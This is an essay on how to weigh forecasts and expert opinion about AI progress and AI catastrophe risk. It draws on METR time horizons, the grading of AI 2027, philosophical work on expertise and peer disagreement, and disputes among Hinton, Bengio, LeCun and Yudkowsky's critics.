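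METR measures an AI system's "time horizon", the length of software task it can complete with a given success rate. Length here means how long the task takes a human expert. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel to predict the longest time horizon that any system would reach at an 80 percent success rate by the end of the year. The record was then about 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes, nearly reaching the experts' median forecast more than seven months before the end of the year.

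The same experts gave an even chance that AI would be able to do eight-hour tasks by 2030. Together, their median answers imply that the horizon would more than double in the last eight months of 2026, and then take three or four years to do so again. The panel may have had reasons to expect this slowdown, but the May result makes the forecast look cautious.

The other result comes from people who expected much faster progress. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems automate coding and then advance to superintelligence during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the speed in the scenario. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion several months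 late. The group also lowered its estimate of how much AI had been speeding up AI research.

Grading a scenario takes judgment. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 percent to 85 percent by mid-2025. Its authors later put the best actual score at 74.5 percent, about a fifth of the predicted gain. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment, gives the same model 80 percent and notes that another model reached 82 percent at the end of September. The two scores for the same model probably differ because the testers allowed different numbers of attempts at each problem.

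The authors' summary figure also depends on how they average. They got 65 percent by averaging over categories such as revenue and benchmarks, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power and they didn't want it to dominate. A plain average of the individual predictions gives 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent. In a later regrading, they put the pace at roughly 70 to 90 percent. By then they had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions from the calculation, which probably raised the figure, since the SWE-bench forecast had gone badly.

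A pace below 100 percent counts only slightly against a scenario of this kind. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Its timeline was close to the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they began writing, so by his estimate there was about an even chance that events would move more slowly.

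The two results are consistent once we compare forecasts of the same quantity. The LEAP experts expected a horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. The central path of the model behind *AI 2027* reaches about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the same date. The May figure was 3.1 hours, so reaching 120 hours by the end of the year would require the horizon to double about every six weeks. The panel's forecast was therefore probably too low and the scenario's probably too high, and the actual horizon could be far from both.

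### Whether to move experts' dates earlier

People who expect AGI soon often cite the tournament to argue that experts' dates for AGI are too late. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Experts gave low probabilities to AI progress that then happened.
2. They did so because they tend to underestimate AI, not because of bad luck on a few questions.
3. The same tendency makes their dates for AGI too late.
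4. They have not yet corrected for it.
5. So we should move their dates earlier.

The claim about low probabilities is true of forecasts from 2021 and 2022. Besides the tournament, Sarma and colleagues cite Jacob Steinhardt's 2021–2023 experiment, in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on MATH and similar tests. The claim is much less true of the 2025 survey, and false of *AI 2027*. "Experts" here covers groups that have erred in different directions.

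How strongly the low probabilities suggest a general tendency depends on how independent the four AI outcomes in the tournament were. They were closely related, since much the same advances in language models lay behind all of them. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 2 in 1,000, which would be strong evidence that both groups were too sceptical. But if related outcomes always happen together, the chance of all of them happening is as high as the chance of the least likely one. On that most generous assumption, the superforecasters gave the whole set a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent. The superforecasters still look too sceptical on these figures, though the experts may just have been unlucky.

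Steinhardt's experiment adds less evidence than an independent test would, because it shares the MATH benchmark with the other study. Epoch AI found a similar overlap among newer benchmarks, where models that do well on one tend to do well on the others, perhaps because they all partly measure the same ability.

The inference from exam scores to AGI is the weakest step. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, and a crucial part of their disagreement is about how much can be inferred from benchmarks. A forecaster who thinks little can be inferred from them can predict every score correctly and still expect AGI in the 2050s. If that forecaster underestimates a score, correcting the mistake need not change their AGI date.

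A surprising result can also change what people think a test measures. Before 2025, many people would have guessed that a machine able to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad would be close to AGI. Then a machine won gold while AI systems still could not do most people's jobs. That is evidence of fast progress, but it also shows that an Olympiad medal requires less general ability than it seemed to. The progress is a reason to expect AGI sooner, but the lesson about the test is a reason to expect it later, and nobody has a good way to measure either effect.

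Evidence from real work is mixed. Benchmark tasks tend to be tidy, with quick feedback, while actual AI research involves enormous codebases and many jobs under way at once. In METR's trial of early-2025 tools, programmers were slower with AI than without it, which shows how far usefulness can lag behind test scores. When Anthropic later surveyed its technical staff, the median respondent reported coding twice as fast with AI. The AI Futures Project thinks even this implies a much smaller speed-up for AI research as a whole, because researchers also have to wait for computing power. Revenue growth, however, suggests that AI is useful in practice, since customers presumably pay for usefulness rather than test scores. The combined revenue of the three companies in the 2025 survey grew almost fivefold in a year, which even very bullish forecasters did not expect.

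The definition of AGI matters too. The mathematics and reading tests are fairly close to the non-physical abilities that LEAP's definition requires. The AI Impacts definition adds physical tasks, which would require capable and affordable robots. The tournament's questions about hydrogen and carbon capture may be the better precedent for that part of the forecast, because they also depended on making and installing machines. Both groups predicted progress too early on those questions.

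If we look only at past forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive, we should correct toward later dates instead, because every predicted date that has passed was too early. This record is as lopsided as the benchmark evidence, since it could not have included a date that was too late. Still, it shows that the direction of the correction depends on which past forecasts one chooses.

Finally, many forecasters have already moved their dates earlier. The dates in the AI Impacts surveys moved much earlier between 2022 and 2024. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi describes further moves in this direction, including by the AI Futures Project, and complains that many look like corrections of an earlier failure to update. If he is right, the new dates already include the correction, and a reader who applied the tournament's lesson to them would be correcting the same mistake twice.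 LEAP's cautious forecast of task length suggests that some experts still haven't updated enough, but it is a single question.

The argument therefore works best against old forecasts. A reader who still relies on a forecast made in 2022 should move its date earlier, especially if it came from a superforecaster. For a forecast made in 2026, the evidence doesn't reliably show how large a correction should be, and it only weakly supports a direction. Armstrong and Sotala's advice to become much less certain about any date for AI did not depend on the mistake in their spreadsheet. A reader who follows it would give more probability to dates both well before and well after the experts' median.

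## When credentials count

If past forecasts can't show whose dates for AGI to trust, a reader might look at the forecasters' qualifications instead. The argument from credentials goes like this:

1. This person is an expert in a field.
2. The claim lies in that field.
3. Experts in that field are reliable on claims of this kind.
4. So the claim is probably true.

An appeal to credentials is usually a good argument. When a structural engineer says a bridge can carry a 40-tonne lorry, the claim is about engineering, and bridges that engineers have approved very rarely fall down.

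How well the argument works for AI depends on the claim. If Yoshua Bengio explains why a certain kind of neural network is hard to train, all three premises hold. If he gives a date for AGI, the third premise fails, because nobody has shown that AI researchers can predict that date reliably. If he says that AGI would probably escape human control, the second premise is in doubt as well, because the claim is partly about governments and markets. The argument works better for his view that human-level machines are possible, which lies in his field, although researchers have had few chances to test their judgment of what a field will eventually achieve.

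Even the first premise is ambiguous, because "expert" has a strong and a weak sense. Goldman separates a field's primary questions, such as when AGI will arrive, from secondary questions about what the evidence is and what prominent researchers make of it. An expert in the strong sense knows an unusual number of true answers to both kinds of question. An expert in the weak sense need only know the evidence and the researchers' opinions. Many people are experts on AGI timing in the weak sense, but no one has shown that they are experts in the strong sense.

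Some fields have no experts in the strong sense. In *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, Grundmann gives the example of Franz Gall, who claimed to read people's characters from the shape of their skulls. Grundmann thinks Gall was never an expert, because nobody can competently judge character that way. Ptolemy was an expert astronomer in his time, even though schoolchildren now know things about the solar system that he didn't. It is too early to tell whether people who forecast AGI dates are more like Ptolemy or Gall.

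### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman asked how a layperson could choose between two rival experts without becoming an expert. He listed five things to look at: the arguments the experts exchange, agreement from other experts, appraisals such as degrees and prizes, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Levy (2024) replies in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that laypeople can't use any of these properly without much of the knowledge they lack.

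Arguments are hard to use because many of their steps are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only specialists can check them. A reader can look up how much companies spend on computing power, but can't as easily find out whether more of it will lead to AGI, which is what the experts dispute. Goldman suggests watching how the experts respond to each other. If one rebuts every point and the other leaves rebuttals unanswered, the first probably knows more. Levy objects that this mostly rewards preparation, so a well-briefed debater will beat a real expert who debates badly. In the AGI debate, both camps have been answering each other for years, and a reader who only counted rebuttals would probably find neither side ahead.

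Agreement among experts provides a little more evidence. Most surveyed AI researchers do not treat the risk of catastrophe as negligible, which is some evidence that it isn't. Goldman thinks that siding with the majority can be reasonable when nearly all the experts agree, but not when the numbers are close, because the smaller group may be more reliable or less dependent on one another. There is no near-unanimous view on when AGI will arrive. Levy adds that outsiders can't easily tell when experts depend on one another too much, because scientists have to rely on colleagues' results all the time and the healthy amount of reliance varies from field to field.

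Goldman treats degrees and prizes as a form of agreement, because the people who award them vouch that the holder has mastered the field's methods and basic facts. They can vouch only for what they know how to judge, and no university tests people on predicting AGI. Levy points out that in long-running disputes both sides usually have excellent credentials. Frederick Seitz, for example, a former president of America's National Academy of Sciences, became an ally of the industries spreading doubt about climate science.

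Interests are often easier for a layperson to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. This gap is a reason to check who funded a study, though it may overstate the bias, since companies might mainly fund research on drugs they already have reason to think are good.

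Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. An ordinary person today can't say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether there is one. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, people who know no astronomy can conclude that she has special knowledge. She can then vouch for her students and colleagues, so a few proven experts can give people reason to trust many unproven ones. Nobody has yet proved themselves at predicting when AGI will arrive, so there is no proven forecaster to vouch for the others.

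Levy warns that even a good record may not be evidence of the relevant skill. If a car's new brakes work, that shows the mechanic can fit brakes, but the old ones may not have needed replacing. Similarly, a laboratory that keeps releasing better models has shown that it can build them, which is a different skill from foreseeing how they will affect society.

Levy accepts that people use all five kinds of evidence and that doing so often helps them, but he thinks they use this evidence to extend trust they already have. When checking credentials, someone who trusts mainstream universities will trust the people those universities appoint, while someone who trusts a contrarian institute will trust its prizewinners. On this view, telling climate sceptics to check credentials more carefully won't help, because they already trust the wrong institutions.

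This is a serious objection to using Goldman's list to decide which camp is right. It has less force against using the list to trust everyone a little less, which takes less knowledge. A reader doesn't need to understand machine learning to see that nobody has a scored record of predicting when AGI will arrive. Levy could answer that the reader knows even this only because she trusts whoever told her. That is true, but neither camp disputes that such a record is missing.

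His own remedy is to change the signals people rely on so that they match reliability better. When trade grew too large for buyers to know sellers personally, trade associations and stock exchanges took over some of the vouching. A public record of scored predictions might similarly vouch for forecasters, though only on questions that get answered soon enough.

### Judging outside one's field

The second premise of the argument from credentials, that the claim lies in the expert's field, often fails. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) uses the title phrase for experts who judge matters outside their field. Ballantyne and Dunning, in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts’ Turf*, give the example of Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who promoted the health benefits of vitamin C against the advice of medical experts. *On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty* quotes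 a passage in which Ballantyne recounts that Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science after researchers tested high doses and didn't find the promised effects.

Pauling's case is clear because medicine had its own experts, who had run the trials. Other cases are less clear. In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, on his blog Noahpinion, Noah Smith asks who decides where a field ends. Ballantyne counts the biologist Richard Dawkins as a trespasser on the philosophy of religion, but Smith notes that religion has been the main subject of Dawkins's career for at least a decade. If philosophers of religion draw the boundary of their field, they can exclude their critics.

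Everyone who predicts AI's long-run effects makes claims outside their own field. An AI researcher who says whether people would keep control of a superintelligence is also making claims about politics and economics, and an economist who does so is making claims about computer science. People who specialise in AI risk have thought about the combined question the longest, but they have no results showing that this has made them reliable.

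"She isn't an AI researcher" is therefore a poor objection to an economist's forecast of AI's effects, unless the forecast depends on a technical mistake. This kind of objection works when other people are experts on the question, as doctors were when the chemist Linus Pauling made claims about vitamin C. It can still apply to parts of a forecast about AI. Virologists are experts on how hard it is to make a pathogen, so a computer scientist who contradicts them about that is in the same position as Pauling.

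Ballantyne recommends modesty. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think trespassing is defensible more often than most philosophers have recognised, provided that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence and a good sense of how and to whom to defer. These conditions are a useful test for AI forecasters. A forecaster who predicts mass unemployment without considering what labour economists say about earlier machines would fail it, whatever they know about neural networks.

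### Drexler and Smalley

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed molecular assemblers, tiny machines that would build things by guiding molecules into exact positions. His MIT doctorate was in molecular nanotechnology, a subject so new that an AI researcher, Marvin Minsky, supervised him. His best-known opponent was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering hollow cages of carbon atoms.

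Smalley argued in 2001 that molecular assemblers could never work. To control a chemical reaction, he said, an assembler would have to manage every atom near the reaction site. Its "fingers" would be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit, and the atoms they carried would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He pointed to the ribosome, the structure in living cells that builds proteins, as proof that molecular machines can assemble things. Smalley answered that ribosomes work in water, which limits what they can make, and that pushing two molecules together doesn't make them react as intended. Neither persuaded the other in their published exchange of 2003.

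The argument from credentials works better for Smalley than for almost anyone who forecasts AGI. The dispute was largely about chemistry, and he was one of the world's leading chemists. His Nobel Prize was good evidence that he understood how carbon atoms bond, and a good reason for Drexler's supporters to answer him properly. But he claimed that no possible design could work, and a career spent on particular molecules gives limited practice in judging every machine that someone might invent. The prize also couldn't show that he had described Drexler's proposal correctly, which was half of what they were arguing about.

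A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed molecular manufacturing in 2006. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems would be able to do, and recommended experiments. Twenty years later, no one has built a general-purpose assembler. A reader who deferred to Richard Smalley, the chemist who argued that such assemblers were impossible, would have been right not to expect one soon, but Smalley's claim may still be wrong.

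### One award, two opinions

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. In December 2024, Hinton said there was a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity within thirty years. In October 2025, he and Bengio signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. In 2026, Bengio was still warning of the danger, while LeCun had "zero concerns" about extinction.

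The argument from credentials leads to opposite conclusions depending on whether it is applied to Bengio, who thinks the danger is serious, or to LeCun, who doesn't. At most two of the three award winners can be right about this, and perhaps only one is.

Differences in training don't explain why Hinton, Bengio and LeCun disagree. LeCun worked in Hinton's research group after his doctorate, and Bengio later worked with LeCun at Bell Labs, according to *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, an essay prompted by Hinton's public warnings in 2023. The essay describes a friend who dismissed worries about AI until he heard Hinton share them, and who then, in its view, moved too far. It argues that the three pioneers deserve more weight than most other sources because they kept working on neural networks when few others did and turned out to be right. But the networks' likeness to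 the brain drew them to the work, and that may not be why the networks succeeded. They also didn't foresee how fast AI would progress in the years before the essay. The essay concludes that the future of AI has no real experts like those in climate science.

A field's pioneers deserve more weight on which methods will work than on what those methods will do to the world. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI has since become good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still need radiologists, and many can't find enough of them. Hinton knew a great deal about image recognition but less about radiologists' other work and how hospitals change.

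### Yudkowsky's track record

Eliezer Yudkowsky has no degree or prize in the field, but many people defer to him about AI risk because he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to develop and spread the concern. By 2022 he was writing as though AI were virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argued that people should give this estimate no more weight than they would give one from any other smart person who had thought about the subject for a long time.

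Garfinkel's main evidence was a list of Yudkowsky's old predictions. In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology "no later than 2010", slightly earlier than the date of around 2013 he attributed to Drexler, and thought it would probably lead to human extinction. In 2001, his institute guessed that its own AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a small team in a basement having a few deep insights and building an AI that could improve itself and soon transform the world. Garfinkel thought the importance of huge amounts of data and computing power since then counted against this picture.

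Garfinkel acknowledged that he had cherry-picked the examples and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He also noted that Hanson had praised an AI project that now looks like a dead end. Such a list shows that claims of an exceptional record need more support than people had given them, but, like the story of Rutherford's "moonshine" remark, it can't show how often a person fails.

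Some critics objected to the examples. One compared the nanotechnology prediction to a silly high-school essay and pointed out that Yudkowsky says on his website that he disowns everything he wrote before 2002. The critic also noted that Yudkowsky had called his forecast of AI by 2010 "only a guess", and thought Yudkowsky had been roughly right in the debate with Hanson. Garfinkel answered that few twenty-year-olds conclude that a new technology is about to kill everyone and then spend years trying to prevent it. The nanotechnology prediction also closely resembles the one Yudkowsky makes now, so it is more relevant than an ordinary youthful mistake.

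Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made a different objection. He argued that people who say new things about a new subject will get some of them wrong, while cautious colleagues have clean records because they never made a large claim. In his view, deference is most useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and Yudkowsky has been unusually good at finding those. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but preferred to correct for that and then give the corrected view considerable weight. He thought that even if Yudkowsky's probabilities were twice as high as they should be, the error would seldom change which research to fund.

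Rohin Shah, another researcher, replied that the exact probability can matter enormously. Preventing a pandemic does people little good if AI is going to kill them anyway, so the value of preventing one is proportional to the chance that AI won't kill them. A 50 percent chance of doom from AI halves that value, while a 99.99 percent chance, which Shah had heard second-hand was Yudkowsky's estimate, reduces it by a factor of 10,000.

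Shah's reply seems right for anyone who wants a probability. Ngo gives a good reason to read Yudkowsky, but finding an important idea and judging how likely it is to be true are different skills. Garfinkel later added that pioneers may even be worse at judging likelihood, because one way to be early is to need less evidence than other people.

He also accepted that his post's conclusion about deference lacked support, because he had not weighed the old mistakes against Yudkowsky's years of thought and original contributions. He wished he had explained how he chose the examples, and thought he might drop one about an abstract argument on how rational agents behave. He still believed that the record showed a substantial bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions.

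### What company leaders stand to gain

Predictions of powerful AI help AI company leaders attract investors and staff. Yet some of these leaders also say AI could be disastrous, and some have called for slowing it down. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Warning that your own product is dangerous can be in your interest, even though companies don't usually advertise such dangers. The warning makes the product sound powerful, and it may lead to rules that large companies can afford more easily than small ones. In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. He had set up his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month, and a pause would have given it time to catch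 up. This doesn't show that he was insincere, as he had been warning about AI for years.

A leader's sacrifices are better evidence of his beliefs than his statements are. A leader who offers to slow down if every rival does the same gives up little if he expects them to refuse. A company that delays a finished product while its competitors sell theirs loses money, so its leaders probably believe the danger is real. The sacrifice is evidence that they are sincere, but they could still be wrong about the danger.

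A financial interest may also result from a belief instead of causing it. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to start AI companies. In 2011, before Google bought DeepMind, its co-founder Shane Legg was already predicting AGI for around 2028. His later wealth can't have produced that forecast, though it may make it harder for him to give it up.

Critics of the companies have interests too. Safety researchers depend on grants from people who think AI is dangerous, and LeCun's company will benefit if language models disappoint. Levy thinks laypeople usually can't tell whose incentives distort more. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is a bigger problem than one person's, because colleagues who have it won't correct it. Nearly everyone in AI, whether hopeful or afraid, gains funding and attention if the public believes AI will soon matter more than anything else.

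### What a reader can infer from credentials

Credentials do support some conclusions about AGI. Before 2023, a common criticism of people who worried about AI was that few leading machine-learning researchers agreed with them. Critics suspected that the worry came from not understanding how the systems work. Hinton and Bengio share the worry and understand neural networks as well as anyone, so it is very unlikely to rest on a beginner's error about how they work. LeCun, who thinks the worry is misplaced, has similar expertise, so his view is also very unlikely to rest on such an error.

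This inference holds only within the expert's field. Pauling won a prize in chemistry but still made a mistake about medicine, and Hinton and Bengio, despite their awards, could have made an elementary mistake about economics or politics in the case for AI risk. A reader who suspects such a mistake should ask an economist or a political scientist about that step of the argument.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the case for an AI catastrophe rests on a basic technical mistake, in which case she would ignore it. If it doesn't, she would put the risk at 10 percent, so her overall estimate is 3 percent (0.3 × 10). She then learns that Hinton and Bengio accept the case and lowers the chance of a basic mistake to 10 percent, which triples her estimate to 9 percent (0.9 × 10). If she treats their credentials as evidence only about technical mistakes, endorsements from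 more prizewinners could not raise her estimate above 10 percent. To go higher, or to decide that 10 percent was too high, she would have to examine the rest of the argument.

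## What follows when experts disagree

Bengio and LeCun seem to understand neural networks equally well, yet Bengio fears that AI could cause a catastrophe and LeCun does not. People draw different conclusions from disagreements like theirs. Some say that everyone else can ignore a danger the experts can't agree on. Others say that governments shouldn't base policy on any probability of catastrophe, high or low. Still others argue that precautions are warranted because so many experts take the risk seriously.

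### Ignoring a danger that experts dispute

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who ran the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in MIT Technology Review that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* describes the poll he cited as evidence. The main American association of AI researchers had sent a single question to 193 of its fellows, whom it elects for long and significant contributions to the field. The question quoted Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when we would achieve it. Eighty fellows replied. None said within 10 years, 7.5 percent said in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent in more than 25 years, and 25 percent never.

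Etzioni called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so he counted 92.5 percent of the replies as support for his view. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that Etzioni hadn't asked anyone whether superintelligence was a threat. They pointed out that Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and he was worried. Bostrom thought the dates in his own survey with Müller were too early, and his case for concern didn't depend on superintelligence being close. Etzioni could equally well have reported that 75 percent of the fellows thought superintelligence was inevitable.

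Dafoe and Russell were right about Etzioni's poll. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 2042, 26 years after the 2016 poll, would have counted as unworried. They pointed to Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, in which more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance of a bad outcome from human-level AI. But that figure combined "on balance bad" with "extremely bad", so it doesn't show how many feared extinction. In his reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He also said that scientists should judge the risk by data, but his own data were about when superintelligence would arrive.

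A better poll would not have rescued the argument, which runs:

1. Experts disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. So nobody has established that it could.
3. People can ignore a danger that nobody has established.

The third step is false. Suppose a reader is 90 percent sure that the sceptics' estimate of the risk, 0.1 percent, is right, and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a worried group's estimate of 20 percent is right instead. Her own estimate should be about 2 percent, twenty times the sceptics' figure. She would have to be about 99.5 percent sure that the sceptics are right to lower her estimate to 0.2 percent, and disagreement among experts is no reason to be that sure of either side.

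There are better reasons than expert disagreement for setting aside the worry about AI extinction. *Big bang, low bar* reports that in 2023 the editors of Nature argued that talk of an AI doomsday distracts people from harm that AI is doing now. Researchers could test this claim by checking whether concern about extinction crowds out concern about, for example, biased software. The argument would matter even if every expert agreed about the risk.

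### Whether any probability should guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) start from the idea that a government owes people a justification when it limits their freedom. If it bans the open release of AI models because a forecaster put the risk of extinction at 10 percent, the companies that lose money can fairly ask where that number came from. Narayanan and Kapoor think that only past cases, a theory, or the forecaster's track record could justify it, and that none of these does so for AI.

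Insurers use past cases to estimate the risk of a car accident. Their estimate might vary by 20 percent depending on which drivers they look at, which is good enough for insurance. To estimate the risk of extinction by AI, people have looked at animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor say that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

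Forecasters can rely on theory when there are no past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but scientists can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and they can use physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin the world's harvests. Forecasters have no equivalent theory for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power AGI will need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain, but this assumption is much shakier, and it doesn't help predict whether people would keep control of AGI.

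The remaining option is to compare the experts' track records. Consider two hypothetical forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One always reports it, while the other reports 1 percent whenever the true probability is lower, and so greatly exaggerates the rarest risks. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, with the Brier score, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first forecaster would get the better score.

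They get such an enormous number partly because their two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the outcomes swamps the difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, most of that luck cancels out. Let e be the lowest probability the second forecaster will give, here 0.01, and let the true probabilities be spread evenly between 0 and 1, as Narayanan and Kapoor assume. The average difference between the two scores is then about e³/3 per question, with a variance of about e⁴/3, and:

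questions needed ≈ 2.7 × (e⁴/3) / (e³/3)² ≈ 8/e² ≈ 80,000

(The 2.7 comes from requiring 95 percent confidence.) About 800 of those questions would concern events with a true probability below 1 percent, and only those 800 affect the result. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call this kind of exaggeration undetectable. But nobody has 800 scored questions about rare events that resemble an AI catastrophe.

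Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who run forecasting tournaments, write in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that tournaments are "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because accurate feedback comes slowly and good early indicators are hard to find.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A commenter on their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know that restrictions would raise it. The commenter also asked why policies shouldn't also have to be good ones if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this by placing the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. For the same reason, they discuss why forecasters might exaggerate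 the risk but not why forecasters might underestimate it. Placing the burden of proof there may be a good rule for deciding who has to make their case to the public, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

A government that leaves AI companies alone is also acting on a view of the risk, even if nobody has written down an estimate. The essay is therefore a convincing argument against policies that make sense at a 10 percent risk but not at 0.1 percent, and a much weaker one against policies that make sense at both.

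### From worried experts to precaution

In May 2023, the heads of the leading AI companies, along with Hinton and Bengio, signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made a "global priority". The statement is the best-known evidence that experts take this risk seriously, and scholars now cite it as a sign of expert concern. *Extinction of the human species* cites it this way when discussing how AI might wipe out humanity.

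A list of signatures is weaker evidence than a survey. The statement gives no probability, so people who put the risk at 1 percent and people who put it at 50 percent could both sign it. The list also leaves out everyone who disagreed or didn't bother to sign. The AI Impacts surveys are better evidence for the same point because they collected probabilities and included people who weren't worried.

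Even in surveys, "taking the risk seriously" can mean very little. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that 77 percent of the AI experts who responded thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 percent thought people generally overstate those risks. Those figures add up to 120 percent, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because people can overstate a risk that still deserves concern.

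Still, the argument for precaution needs less than the argument for ignoring the risk does. It doesn't require the worried experts to be right, only that they have a reasonable chance of being right. How much precaution this justifies depends on the cost:

break-even probability = cost of the measure / (loss from the catastrophe × share of the risk the measure removes)

Suppose that a catastrophe would cost 10,000 units and that a measure would remove a tenth of the risk (the numbers are invented). If the measure costs 1 unit, it is worth taking if the risk is above 0.1 percent. If it costs 100 units, the risk has to be above 10 percent. Two people who put the risk at 0.12 percent and 20 percent should both support the cheap measure, and they will disagree only about the expensive one. In a 2023 debate organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, one sceptic went further, saying that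 a 1 percent chance of most of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25 percent chance.

Signatures on a statement about AI risk can't settle whether a policy would reduce that risk. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI development would increase the risk, the share of risk removed in the formula is negative, and no probability of catastrophe would justify the restriction. The 2023 statement didn't recommend any particular measure. The October 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, but whether a ban would work is a question for people who study treaties and enforcement.

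### Disagreement between equals

The reader still has to decide how far to move her own estimate when people she respects disagree with it. Philosophers usually start with a simpler case, a disagreement between "epistemic peers", who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In an example from David Christensen, two friends split a restaurant bill equally and work out the shares in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have been equally reliable in the past, so each should become much less sure of their own answer and treat the other's as about equally likely to be right.

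Adam Elga defended a general version of this, the equal-weight view. He thinks that when you disagree with someone, you should trust yourself only as much as you would have expected to before working on the question. On his view, you can't rate the other person's judgment lower just because she disagrees with you. If you could, you might disagree with her a hundred times, side with yourself each time, and conclude that you were the better judge without checking any of the answers.

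Thomas Kelly objected that this view ignores the evidence the two people started with. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20 percent, but two peers misread it and reach 70 and 90 percent. If they both move to 80, their estimate is no more reasonable than before, because averaging two mistakes doesn't correct them. And if one peer had read the evidence correctly and reached 20 percent, Kelly thinks she would have less reason to move than the one who got it wrong. Kelly's objection is a good account of who is in fact being reasonable, but it is little help to a peer trying to find out whether she made the mistake, because both peers believe they read the evidence correctly.

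It is hard to say who counts as a peer in the debate about AI. Domain experts and superforecasters have different skills. They were about equally accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether they are equally good at estimating the risk of extinction. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, once concluded that no existing field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI, according to *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*. If he was right, we can't rely on any established profession to judge whether two people are peers.

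Elga noticed a further problem, which arises when two friends, Ann and Beth, disagree about abortion and many related moral questions. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about nearly all the related questions, so she doesn't regard Beth as her equal on the subject, and she has no neutral way to check whether she is right to. Similarly, people who expect a catastrophe from AI often disagree with sceptics about how soon powerful AI will arrive, whether it will have goals of its own, and how well governments will react. Each side can cite what it sees as the other's mistakes on these questions as a reason not to treat the other as a peer.

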